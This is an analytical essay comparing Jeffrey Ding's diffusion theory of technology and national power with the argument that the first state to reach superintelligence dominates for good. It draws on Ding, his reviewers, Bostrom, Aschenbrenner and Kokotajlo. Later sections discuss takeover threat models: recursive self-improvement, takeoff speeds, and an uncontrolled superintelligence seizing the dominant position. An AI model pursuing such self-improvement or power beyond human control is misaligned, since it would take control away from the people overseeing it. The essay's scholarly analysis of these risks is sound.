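# Does spreading a technology matter more than inventing it first? Diffusion theory and the race to superintelligence

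## The two claims and the terms they use

Historians and political scientists have long asked how a country turns a new technology into national power. One answer is that it has to get the technology before its rivals do. Another is that it has to put the technology to use across its whole economy, and that being first doesn't matter much. In the 2020s, people have debated which answer applies to artificial intelligence, mostly in arguments about the United States and China.

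Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for coming first in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. If AI progress speeds up sharply, Aschenbrenner wrote, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In those months the leader's AI might go from roughly human ability to well beyond any person's, and the leader might use it to disable a rival's armed forces before the rival had anything comparable. The second country could stay behind for good. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company with its own stake in the contest, puts the best American systems already at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

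Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks past leads of this kind made little difference. In a podcast interview, The New Bazaar's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding gave the example of Sputnik, the first satellite, which the Soviet Union launched before the United States built the economy that used satellites. Based on earlier technologies, Ding expects AI to take "multiple decades" to have a major effect, and the country that spreads it most widely to come out ahead.

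Two views of how AI will improve underlie this debate. *Diffuse and Democratize*, a paper on US strategy from Georgetown's law school, contrasts sudden breakthroughs, like those of the early nuclear age, with slow improvement in which adaptation matters more than any single moment.

The debate includes international relations scholars such as Ding, AI forecasters such as Aschenbrenner, economists who model growth, and national security analysts at think tanks. They have studied different things, so they use some of the same words differently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that international relations scholars have written overwhelmingly about "narrow" AI, which is built for particular domains. The forecasters write about systems that nobody has built yet.

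### General-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, finds uses across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. These three marks go back to a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who named them technical improvement, pervasiveness and innovational complementarities. (The usual abbreviation, GPT, is also the name of OpenAI's family of models. There the letters stand for something else.)

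The last mark means that users must invent things too before the technology delivers its full benefit, and that their inventions then make the technology itself more worth improving. Electricity is the standard example. Factory owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts, as Ding told The New Bazaar, and they gained little. The gains came when they powered each machine separately and rebuilt the factory floor to suit.

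Most lists of general-purpose technologies include the steam engine, electricity and the computer. To judge newer candidates, Ding asks which technology will change the other more. Advances in AI will change how firms design and build electric cars, but advances in electric cars will do very little for AI, so AI looks like a general-purpose technology and the electric car does not. Another clue is that patents citing machine-learning patents come from a wider range of fields than patents citing biotechnology patents. These are early indicators and could be wrong. Some twenty years ago, many people wrongly expected nanotechnology to transform the economy.

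### Two things called diffusion

Invention means making the first working version of a technology. Diffusion, in Ding's sense, is the technology's spread into effective everyday use across an economy. For example, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review of Ding's book, dates the electrical generator to 1871 and notes that American industry did not electrify widely until decades later.

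Many writers also use "diffusion" to mean a rival country acquiring the technology, but that is a different event, and "copying" is a clearer name for it. Suppose an American lab builds a model that reads medical scans better than any radiologist, and eight months later a Chinese lab has one just as good. Whether the Chinese lab stole the model, imitated it or worked out the method for itself, the American lead is gone. Copying is then complete, but diffusion may have barely begun, because hospitals in both countries still have to connect the model to their records, settle who is liable for its mistakes, retrain staff and change the order in which doctors see patients. A factory that wants AI to spot defects would have to make similar changes.

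Something like the first half of this happened in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 appeared to match the leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and many people concluded that the United States and China were bound to converge. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a post that accompanies a RAND report of the same name, distinguishes convergence in what the best models can do from convergence in economic results, and R1's release did not by itself put AI to use in Chinese factories.

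The confusion matters because the two processes affect a leader in opposite ways: copying shrinks the lead, while diffusion at home increases what the leader gets out of it. An analyst who writes that "AI is diffusing fast" may therefore be reporting either good or bad news for the same country.

Sources use these terms differently. The RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), uses "deployment" for use within an economy and reserves "diffusion" for the process by which followers catch up. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the United States should hold an advantage in "global diffusion", so there the word covers the spread of AI across borders, including to customers. Anthropic mostly avoids the word "diffusion". It lists domestic adoption and global distribution as separate fronts of competition, and accuses Chinese labs of copying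 by "distillation", which means training one model on the outputs of another.

Copying also tends to get cheaper once a lab has shown that a capability is possible, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and know-how spreads (Sytsma, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, 2026). Ding's theory relies on both processes. Ding argues that no country can keep a technology as broad as AI to itself, so countries are left to compete over how well they use it.

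### Frontier, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including unreleased ones. Anthropic's researchers were working with its Mythos Preview model in March 2026, and in April the company gave it to selected partners only. A comparison of public products would have left it out. An argument about which state is ahead may well depend on such unreleased systems.

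Writers use two further terms for levels of AI ability, and not very consistently. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches capable people at all kinds of tasks. Rendall and colleagues define it as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, require it to cover all cognitive domains and to be able to pursue complex goals over long periods without supervision. Sytsma needs a definition that can be used in equations, and so assumes a system that can replace human labour in any productive task.

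Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) records a stricter usage, in which superintelligence must exceed the combined intelligence of humanity. The exact threshold may matter less than it seems, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that states could plausibly race towards any AI powerful enough to let its owner take control over everyone else, whatever it is called.

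Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds "We are not there yet." Anthropic says its model Claude writes most of the company's code and runs experiments well once someone has specified them, but people are still much better at choosing which problems are worth working on.

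An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough that AI progress accelerates sharply. Recursive self-improvement could also happen without an explosion, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, the extra research labour might only keep progress at its old pace. When Ding's critics say that AI differs from electricity and the steam engine, they usually have recursive self-improvement in mind. Ding calls the suggestion reasonable, but expects that putting AI to commercial use will be "a little messier than that".

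### Three kinds of advantage

"Winning" in AI can mean different things. In the weakest sense, it means gaining a temporary lead in capability, deployment or infrastructure, which Sytsma calls a first-mover advantage. Sputnik was one such lead, and the atomic bomb was another, since only the United States had it from 1945 until the Soviet test of 1949. A temporary lead can still be very valuable, depending on what its owner can do before it ends. Sam Roggeveen, in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, argues that the Second World War would have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the bomb first, but that it is less clear how much coming second or third mattered in the Cold War.

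A country has economic leadership when its economy is the most productive among the great powers and stays so for a long period. Ding measures this by output per worker, or by total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. The leader grows richer and usually stronger, but its rivals remain independent, and one of them may later overtake it, as the United States overtook Britain. Ding's diffusion theory is about which country gains this kind of advantage.

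The race argument is about domination that rivals cannot undo. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to permit "complete world domination". Sytsma has since added an economic counterpart, the decisive economic advantage, in which a lead compounds through better AI, wider use and more investment until no policy open to the rival can close the gap in time to matter. It can follow from a decisive strategic advantage or grow out of a modest lead without a superweapon. Sytsma notes that it is a capacity to dominate, which a government might have without wishing to use it.

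A temporary lead turns into domination only if the leader can do something irreversible while it lasts, or if the lead starts to widen. The technology analyst Dan Wang, whom Roggeveen quotes at length, doubts that the United States would get the chance to dominate. He thinks Chinese labs are close enough behind that they would probably have superintelligence soon after, unless it proves decisive at once.

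### The claim of fact and the claim about policy

The race argument makes the factual claim that the first state to reach superintelligence gains lasting dominance, and the policy claim that a state should therefore try to be first. Aschenbrenner makes both in a single chapter, moving directly from the decisive military advantage to the statement that "the United States must win". In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China drew a similar conclusion and recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

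Amadori and colleagues call the factual part the "dominance doctrine" and note that it depends on the state being able to control its superintelligence. If the state develops superintelligence first but cannot control it, the AI gains the dominant position instead.

Getting from the fact to the policy takes further assumptions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four behind the view that a state should race: AGI is feasible soon; sole control of it gives a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security depends heavily on who has that control; and some rival is racing already or probably will. Together these make a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated. Suppose two states each score 3 if both hold back. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other 0. If both race, each scores 2. Racing scores higher whatever the other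 state does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up with 2 instead of 3. Any numbers in the same order would give the same result.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then accept all four assumptions for the sake of argument and still find severe problems with racing. A race raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI, so the scores for racing are too high. They also question some of the assumptions, including the idea that a rival's choice is fixed, since one state's restraint or haste can change what the other does. Rendall and colleagues likewise take the prospect of dominance seriously and count it among the reasons a race would be dangerous.

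*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the size of the prize and the harm from disaster as separate variables. The winner's advantage ranges from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes all. The harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed 1, because human extinction would outweigh any strategic gain. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For a much cruder calculation than the model's own, suppose that one state is certain to win, the prize is the full 1, and a pause is worth 0. Racing is then worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm from catastrophe, which is negative once that harm exceeds about 5.7. Anyone who rates extinction as worse than that can accept the factual claim in full and still oppose the race.

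Conversely, some reject the idea of a finish line but still want the United States to lead. Anthropic writes that "race" gives a false impression of a finish line after which one side has won conclusively, yet it urges the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Ding also expects no such finish, and wants the United States to prevail in what he calls a marathon of adoption. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not count either position as support for racing, because by their definition a race needs a defined end. They note that countries compete over economic output all the time without being in a GDP race.

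## Diffusion theory and its evidence from three industrial revolutions

Ding told a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025) that he had studied earlier industrial revolutions for lessons about great-power competition in AI, and that the cases repeatedly failed to fit the usual account of how technology makes a country powerful. The research became his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021), and then a book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Both cover three contests. Britain rose to economic preeminence during the first industrial revolution, in the decades around 1800. The United States overtook Britain during the second, between about 1870 and 1914. Japan unsuccessfully challenged the United States during the third, the computer revolution of the late twentieth century.

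### Two accounts of how technology shifts economic power

The usual account is leading-sector theory, in which a country rises by monopolising innovation, and its profits, in a few new and fast-growing industries. Wellisz, in a review for the IMF (2024), credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising it. Suppose one country's firms are the first to make a synthetic dye. For some years nobody else can make it, so they charge high prices, grow quickly and put the profits into the next product. Foreign firms eventually learn the process, and the profits shrink. By then the first country is ahead, and it stays there as long as it keeps making the next breakthrough before its rivals.

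Ding accepts that technological revolutions can change which country leads, and that a country does better when its institutions suit the new technology. But in diffusion theory, the technologies that matter are general-purpose ones, and the state that best spreads such a technology through its economy gains economic leadership. The two theories' predictions differ on four points.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
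|---|---|---|
| When the largest gains come | Soon after the breakthrough | Late, often decades after it |
| Which phase gives the advantage | Innovation, while rivals have nothing comparable | Adoption across the home economy |
| How broadly growth is spread | A few new industries | Many industries, old and new |
| Which institutions matter | Those that train top experts and keep discoveries at home | Those that train large numbers of ordinary engineers |

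An industry's contribution to national productivity growth is roughly its share of the economy multiplied by its own productivity growth. A hypothetical new industry that makes up 4% of the economy and improves by 10% a year adds 0.4 percentage points. A hypothetical general-purpose technology that raises productivity by only 1% a year, but in industries covering 70% of the economy, adds 0.7 points. New industries usually start small, so even very fast growth in one of them barely changes the national total. A general-purpose technology also adds almost nothing at first, because hardly anyone uses it yet, but its contribution grows as more industries adopt it.

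Leading-sector theorists reply that a new industry makes other industries grow too. Cotton mills, for example, bought machinery, coal and shipping. So besides showing that the leading sectors were small, Ding has to show that growth elsewhere came from a technology many industries shared, rather than from the leading sector's orders and profits.

### Skill infrastructure and the causal chain

Ding's explanation starts with the fact that, in a general-purpose technology's early years, very few engineers know how to adapt it to each industry. Ding uses the term "skill infrastructure" for the schools, training systems and professional bodies that increase their number.

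Suppose gunmakers have begun to use machine tools that cut metal precisely, and a sewing-machine firm wants them too. If only a dozen inventors understand the tools, the firm will have to wait. But if a nearby college trains fifty competent mechanical engineers a year, and a professional society has published standard sizes for screws and gauges, the firm can hire an engineer and buy most of what it needs from a catalogue. Makers of bicycles and farm equipment can do the same. Each new user runs into new problems, and the toolmakers build the solutions into their next models. So skill infrastructure leads many industries to adopt the tools, which raises productivity in each of them, and national productivity keeps growing for as long as people find new uses.

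Modest differences in growth can then change which country leads. If a country starts at 80% of the leader's productivity and grows by 2% a year while the leader grows by 1%, it catches up after about 23 years. After 40 years it is almost 19% ahead. No single breakthrough decides the outcome, and people might not notice the change for a long time.

The kind of skill matters as well as the amount. Ding thinks a country should care more about the average engineer. Leading-sector theory would instead have it train a small number of outstanding specialists, fund advanced research and stop its discoveries from leaking abroad. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), published in *Asia Policy*, collects four reviews of the book and a reply from Ding. Two of the reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, found this part of the theory too loose.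 They wanted Ding to specify in advance which arrangements make skill infrastructure effective, instead of inferring from a country's success that it must have had them.

Ding concedes that he does not specify the arrangements. He replies that they have changed from one revolution to the next, from night lectures for British mechanics to formal degrees in computer science, but have always served to broaden and systematise engineering knowledge. This is fair as far as it goes, but the theory then needs a measure of training that is separate from adoption. If the only sign of good skill infrastructure is that the technology spread, the infrastructure cannot be used to explain the spread. Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI is a special case, because it replaces workers and might drive its own diffusion, in which case a shortage of engineers would matter much less.

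### How Ding compares the theories

Ding's thesis uses process tracing, a method in which the researcher follows the steps of a case in order and checks which explanation fits them. For each revolution, it lists the candidate leading sectors and general-purpose technologies. It then compares the two theories on when the gains came, which phase gave one country its advantage and how broadly growth was spread, before turning to the institutions behind these patterns.

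He also checks two other explanations in every case. One is that a foreign threat pushes a government to invest in technology. The other, from the "varieties of capitalism" school in political economy, is that countries are good at different kinds of innovation depending on how their firms deal with each other. Firms in some countries, such as the United States, work mainly through markets, while in others, such as Germany and Japan, firms, banks and unions coordinate more closely.

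Ding wants to explain economic leadership, which he measures by productivity. He compares only states that rank in the top six on a measure combining the size of an economy with its efficiency, which excludes small rich countries like Switzerland. A historian who measures power by steel output, share of world trade or the size of a navy might accept all of Ding's productivity figures and still conclude that a different country led.

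### Britain: iron machinery and cotton

Popular accounts of the first industrial revolution usually begin with cotton. British inventors mechanised spinning in the 1760s and 1770s, the mills grew extremely fast, and cotton goods became Britain's largest export. Leading-sector theory would predict this pattern.

Ding gives more weight to iron, particularly iron machinery. In 1784 Henry Cort patented a process for making wrought iron with coal instead of scarce charcoal. As iron got cheaper, mechanics used it for gears, shafts and frames that they had previously made of wood, and iron machinery spread into many trades besides textiles. The timing of Britain's growth supports Ding's case. Most economic historians now think the British economy as a whole grew slowly in the late eighteenth century and sped up only some decades later, well after the breakthroughs in spinning. In a review of the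 book for *Asia Policy*, Victor Seow, a historian of technology at Harvard, sums up Ding's view that Britain led because mechanisation spread across many sectors rather than because it dominated a single new industry.

On institutions, diffusion theory claims that Britain had an unusually large supply of people who could build, install and repair machines. The political scientist Daniel Drezner, another of the *Asia Policy* reviewers, summarises the argument as saying that British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes taught working men in the evenings, but most date from the 1820s or later, so they explain how mechanisation continued better than how it began. For the earlier years, the explanation has to rely largely on apprenticeship.

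The First Industrial Revolution is probably the least certain of the three cases. National statistics for the period are reconstructions, and historians have revised them several times. The effects of cotton and iron are also hard to separate, because cotton mills were among the largest buyers of iron machinery. A defender of leading-sector theory can argue that machine makers learned their trade by meeting demand from cotton. Ding also considers the steam engine and the factory system as candidate general-purpose technologies, but he mainly compares cotton with iron. Steam made its largest contribution to British productivity after about 1830, too late to explain Britain's rise.

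### The United States and Germany: machine tools and dyes

In the second industrial revolution, the United States succeeded Britain as the productivity leader, even though Germany had the most impressive new industry. German chemists were the best anywhere, and German firms made over 85% of the world's dyestuffs in 1913, but this near-monopoly in an advanced industry did not bring Germany economic leadership.

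Ding's explanation is what contemporaries called the American system of manufactures. Workers used specialised machine tools to make parts so nearly identical that each would fit any copy of the product. Gunmakers used the method first, followed by makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. All these industries had to cut, drill and grind metal accurately, so a toolmaker who solved a problem for one could sell the solution to the next. By 1907, machine intensity (roughly, the machinery in use per worker) was more than twice as high in the United States as in Britain or Germany.

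Americans also built more engineering schools. The country had 6 in 1862, the year Congress gave the states land to fund colleges of agriculture and the "mechanic arts", and 126 by 1917. These counts provide the separate measure of skill infrastructure that testing the theory requires, but they don't show which way the cause ran. Factories that already used a lot of machinery needed engineers, and their demand may have filled the new schools. American employers also had a reason to buy machines regardless of the colleges, because wages were high, and they sold into a very large home market.

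The chemical industry followed a similar pattern. Germany led in new compounds, but in Wei and Solingen's account of Ding's argument, the United States gained more by scaling up basic chemical processes across many industries.

Ding also reports that the "great inventions," among them electricity and the internal combustion engine, produced only 29% of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1909. This seriously weakens the view that a handful of breakthroughs made the United States rich before the First World War. It gives less support to Ding's own candidate, machine tools, because they were only one of the sources of the other 71%. The figure is low partly because electricity, now a common yardstick for AI, had yet to do much for American factories. Its big effect on manufacturing came in the 1920s, after the United States had overtaken Britain.

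How successful Germany looks depends on the outcome measured. In 1913 it made more than twice as much steel as Britain, and Ding refers in the abstract of his thesis to "America and Germany's overtaking of Britain". But Ding's theory is about productivity, in which only the United States took the lead. The German example counts against the idea that monopolising an advanced industry makes a whole economy the most productive. It does not settle whether dominance in chemicals and steel made Germany more dangerous to its neighbours.

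A companion article, *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), compares the American case with the Soviet Union after the Second World War. Ding's *Research* page explains that the article is about how to judge a rising power. An observer who looked only at pioneering science would have underestimated the United States in the late nineteenth century and overestimated the Soviet Union in the 1950s.

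### Japan: electronics without computerisation

In the first two revolutions, the new productivity leader was also strong in several new industries. Wei and Solingen point out that a country with an early monopoly may also be more likely to spread the technology widely, which makes it hard to tell whether the monopoly or the diffusion made it rich. Japan helps separate the two explanations because it had the leading sectors without the diffusion.

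For decades Japan looked like the next economic leader. Ding told EIG (2024), a Washington economic policy group, that Japan's productivity rose from about 30% of the American level to within 5% of it at one point. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and were strong in semiconductors, and between 1960 and 1990 Japan's leading sectors grew faster than the American ones. Under leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States. But its productivity growth fell from 2.4% a year in the 1980s to 0.2% in the 1990s, and it stopped catching up.

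Ding's explanation is that Japan was much better at making electronics than at using computers. Computer use was especially weak in services, which made up a large part of the economy. American firms put computers into far more kinds of work, and the gap in computerisation between the two countries widened during the 1990s, just as Japanese productivity stalled. He traces this gap to training, since American universities had built up computer science as a discipline and trained many more people in the relevant skills.

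One rival reading is that the United States won back the leading sectors. By the 1990s Microsoft and Intel controlled the most profitable parts of the personal computer, a pattern that political economists call "Wintelism", and Japanese hardware makers earned much less. Ding discusses this possibility in a separate section of the thesis. The best way to decide between the readings would be to find out where American productivity growth came from in those years. Growth mostly from firms that made chips and software would support leading-sector theory, while growth mostly from the shops, banks and warehouses that used them would favor diffusion theory.

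Japan's lost decade may also have had financial causes. Share and land prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s, and banks carried bad loans for years. Because Japan is a single case, it is difficult to say how much slow computerisation contributed to the slowdown.

David Kang, an international relations scholar at the University of Southern California, objects that Japan was always too small to overtake the United States. With about a third of the American population, he argues, it would have needed three times the American income per head just to match the size of the American economy. If he is right, Japan's failure is not evidence for diffusion theory.

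Ding corrects Kang's ratio, since Japan had about half the American population. (Kang puts the United States at 350 million people in the 1990s, but the 1990 census counted about 249 million.) More importantly, Ding says that his theory is about productivity among great powers, and that population is the wrong test of which countries are great powers. He prefers the political scientist Michael Beckley's measure, which multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per head. By Ding's figures, Japan's GDP reached 71% of the American level in the early 1990s and its GDP per head about 85%. Japan therefore scored about 0.6 on Beckley's measure against 1 for the United States, which made it a real challenger.

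The two percentages are inconsistent, though, because a country with half the people and 85% of the income per head has an economy about 43% as large, not 71%. The higher figure presumably uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong. Using 43% lowers Japan's score to about 0.37. Kang is therefore right that Japan could not realistically have matched total American output.

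But population does not explain why Japanese productivity stopped catching up with American productivity. Japan had fewer people than the United States the whole time it was climbing from 30% to 95% of the American level, so something else must have ended the climb. Ding's theory tries to explain why it ended.

Kang's second explanation, which he calls cultural in a wide sense, is that Japan became comfortable and would not reform. Its economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019, and the number of Japanese students in the United States fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023. Ding's reply does not address this explanation. Most of the evidence comes from long after the slowdown began, so Japan's inward turn may be as much a result of stagnation as a cause. Kang's explanation could also fit within Ding's, because a country that avoids disruptive reform will probably be slow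 to reorganise its offices around computers.

Kang reasons that China, with four times the American population, needs only a quarter of American income per head to catch up. Its economy would then be as large as the American one, and its score on Beckley's measure would be 0.25. Ding puts China's present GDP at around 65% of the American level, which implies a score of only about 0.11. By this standard China has further to go than Japan did at its peak. Kang also cites Ding's own book, which attributes 78% of Chinese growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising total factor productivity. A country that grows by becoming more efficient, and not just by adding workers and machines, may go on catching up for a long time. Ding answers that China's level of productivity is still far behind, which is compatible with Kang's point about its growth.

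### Software skills and computerisation in other countries

Three case studies of great powers can't show whether skill infrastructure matters in other countries, so the sixth chapter of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, "A Statistical Analysis of Software Engineering Skill Infrastructure and Computerization", examines a much larger group. Ding finds that countries with better training in software engineering also use computers more widely. Wei and Solingen think it sensible to use the historical chapters to show the mechanism at work and the statistics to show how far it generalises.

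The test covers only the first step, from skills to adoption. It does not show that computerisation then made a country more productive than its rivals, and most of the countries in a sample like this were never candidates for economic leadership. The direction of cause is uncertain for the same reason as in the American case, because a country with many computers has good reason to train programmers. Wealth may explain both, since rich countries can afford universities as well as computers. Statisticians can adjust for income, but other factors that help a country both train programmers and adopt computers are harder to measure.

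Seow points out that diffusion is hard to measure, because somebody has to decide what counts as successful use, and systems that seem coherent from a distance are often uneven in practice. A firm may buy computers and use them as typewriters. Since diffusion theory is about effective everyday use, the number of machines installed is only a rough guide.

### Choosing the technology after the fact

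Drezner finds the historical argument persuasive and agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors. His main objection is that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in retrospect, so for anyone making decisions now, he writes, the difference between a general-purpose technology and a leading sector is "a distinction without a difference". Green technology might turn out to matter more than AI, and it would probably need different institutions.

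Ding replies that forecasters can do better than guess. The economist Sergio Petralia has measured how general a technology is by collecting the patents that use its vocabulary and counting how many technological classes they fall into. A technology that turns up in many classes early on is a good candidate for a general-purpose technology. Ding also mentions the European Commission's attempt to identify "key enabling technologies", but that example helps Drezner, because the Commission's original list included nanotechnology, one of the wrong guesses of that period. Patent counts can show that inventors in many fields are interested in a technology, but not that ordinary firms will find it worth using.

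Drezner is thinking of policymakers, but hindsight is also a problem for the historical evidence. Ding's comparison rests on iron rather than steam in the British case, and on machine tools rather than electricity in the American case. He has good reason for both choices, because a technology can't have caused a change of leadership that happened before it spread. Still, a researcher who already knows which country won, and when, has a good chance of finding a broad technology that spread there at about the right time. Leading-sector theorists have the same freedom, and Ding's thesis includes a table of their conflicting lists of leading sectors.

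Ding's account to ECIPE shows that he arrived at the theory by studying these revolutions, so their agreement with it is weaker support than a successful prediction about new cases would be. New cases are hard to find, because there have been only three industrial revolutions by the usual count and Ding has studied more or less all of them. Only two ended with a new leader. Having so few cases weakens any theory of this kind, including leading-sector theory, which has to rely on the same episodes.

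Even with these reservations, the evidence against leading-sector theory is much stronger than the evidence that skill infrastructure in particular caused success. Germany in 1913 and Japan in 1990 both had what leading-sector theory requires, and neither became the productivity leader. To reject Ding's alternative, a critic would need an example of a great power that spread a general-purpose technology more widely than its rivals but still fell behind them in productivity, and none of the reviewers offers one.

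### Long lags and short political careers

Drezner also doubts that governments can act on the theory, because the lag between a technology's arrival and its effect on productivity is so long. The economist Zvi Griliches showed in the 1950s that a new technology could take a generation to reach its best use in a single sector. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, where it did appear a few years later. If Ding is right, a change of economic leadership is under way decades before anyone can see it, and no politician gets much credit for training engineers whose work will show results in thirty years. Drezner adds that even the best grand strategy would then fail if another country adopted the technology faster.

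Ding thinks Congress can sometimes plan this far ahead. He cites the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which includes programmes to train scientists and engineers, though he adds that the government still has to implement them fully. Even if leaders never take the long view, he thinks the theory can help them avoid mistakes such as turning away Chinese students, who add to the American supply of AI engineers. He says his job was to find out how technological revolutions affect the rise and fall of great powers, and that putting the answer into practice is up to policymakers.

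That seems right as a defence of the theory, which could be true and still be very hard to use. But it does not answer Drezner's last complaint, that the book is "devoid of politics". If skill infrastructure is so valuable, it is odd that only some great powers build it. Ding's reply offers a partial explanation. Spreading a technology benefits many firms and workers a little, so each has little reason to lobby for it, whereas backing one leading industry benefits a small group who know they will gain. He suggests that countries with decentralised education and research systems may cope better because they can respond more quickly when employers need new skills, but he leaves this for further research.

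## The case that the first state to superintelligence wins for good

In each of Ding's three revolutions, people did the inventing, so the pace of improvement depended on how many engineers a country could train. The race argument is about a machine that could take over that work. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

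Gizmodo calls this passage a proof, but it doesn't establish how fast the process would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, quotes it at the start of a paper that treats the growth rate as an unsolved problem. People who quote Good often cut his condition that the machine has to be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Nick Bostrom considered competitors, which Good's passage leaves out, in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The answer depends largely on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the "takeoff", the climb from roughly human ability to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book, lists Bostrom's three cases. A slow takeoff lasts decades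 or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A project with a six-month lead would finish a one-week takeoff before the second project started its own, but the same lead would hardly matter if the takeoff lasted thirty years. Bostrom thought the leader might gain the advantage even without a fast takeoff.

He also described a "crossover", the point after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Before then, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. Katja Grace (2014) remarked in *Superintelligence 7* that this suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the AI. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a very fast change could be decisive, especially if it surprised people, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. He noted that a team with a budget of $1 billion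 would have only a modest fraction of world output even after a 10,000-fold rise in productivity. A large state starts from a much better position. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it could match everyone else combined by tripling its own output while theirs stayed the same.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* made the contest one between states, and put it close at hand. The series, as *Summary of Situational Awareness* condenses it, predicts AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman systems about a year later. His argument and its relatives rest on five premises:

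1. AI can automate AI research.
2. The feedback turns a small lead in AI into a large one.
3. Rivals cannot copy the leader's advances fast enough to keep up.
4. Capability turns quickly into military or economic power.
5. The leader can lock in its advantage before it fades.

The conclusion requires all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would give the conclusion about a 33% chance. A one-in-three chance of permanent domination by a foreign power would still alarm most governments, so the argument can affect policy even if its conclusion is improbable.

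### Automated research and the widening lead

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. If its owner made 10,000 copies, they would in theory do the work of a million researchers. The paper uses the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous research of this kind, to distinguish it from research in which AI only assists.

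They assume this workforce would make AI development only ten times faster, enough to fit a decade of progress into a year. The caution is sensible, since a million researchers would still have to share a limited number of computer chips for their experiments. Amadori and colleagues report the usual reply, that AI would ease the shortage by helping to design and produce better chips. But chip factories take years to build, so the reply is less convincing for a lead of a few months.

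The second premise is that automation favours whoever is already ahead. Once AI does the research, the lab with the best AI also has the best researchers, so it improves fastest. Amadori and colleagues describe a belief that, from then on, the gap could only grow. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But an acceleration that everyone shares would not separate the leader from the rest. The runner-up might get its own automated researchers a few months later and follow the same path.

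### Kokotajlo's gradual route and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2019 that one project could gain a decisive advantage without any sudden jump. He supposed that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years has probably been enough to defeat everyone else, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough with AI. He argued that leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and that a company that hoarded its ideas might keep one for a few years. He thought no country managed this during the Industrial Revolution because rivals had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy, whereas a single company would leak much less during a short takeoff.

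Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in January 2021. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explained that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks. If the rival discovers 100 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rival finds those 300 ideas in under four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would have to keep 3,000 ideas to itself.

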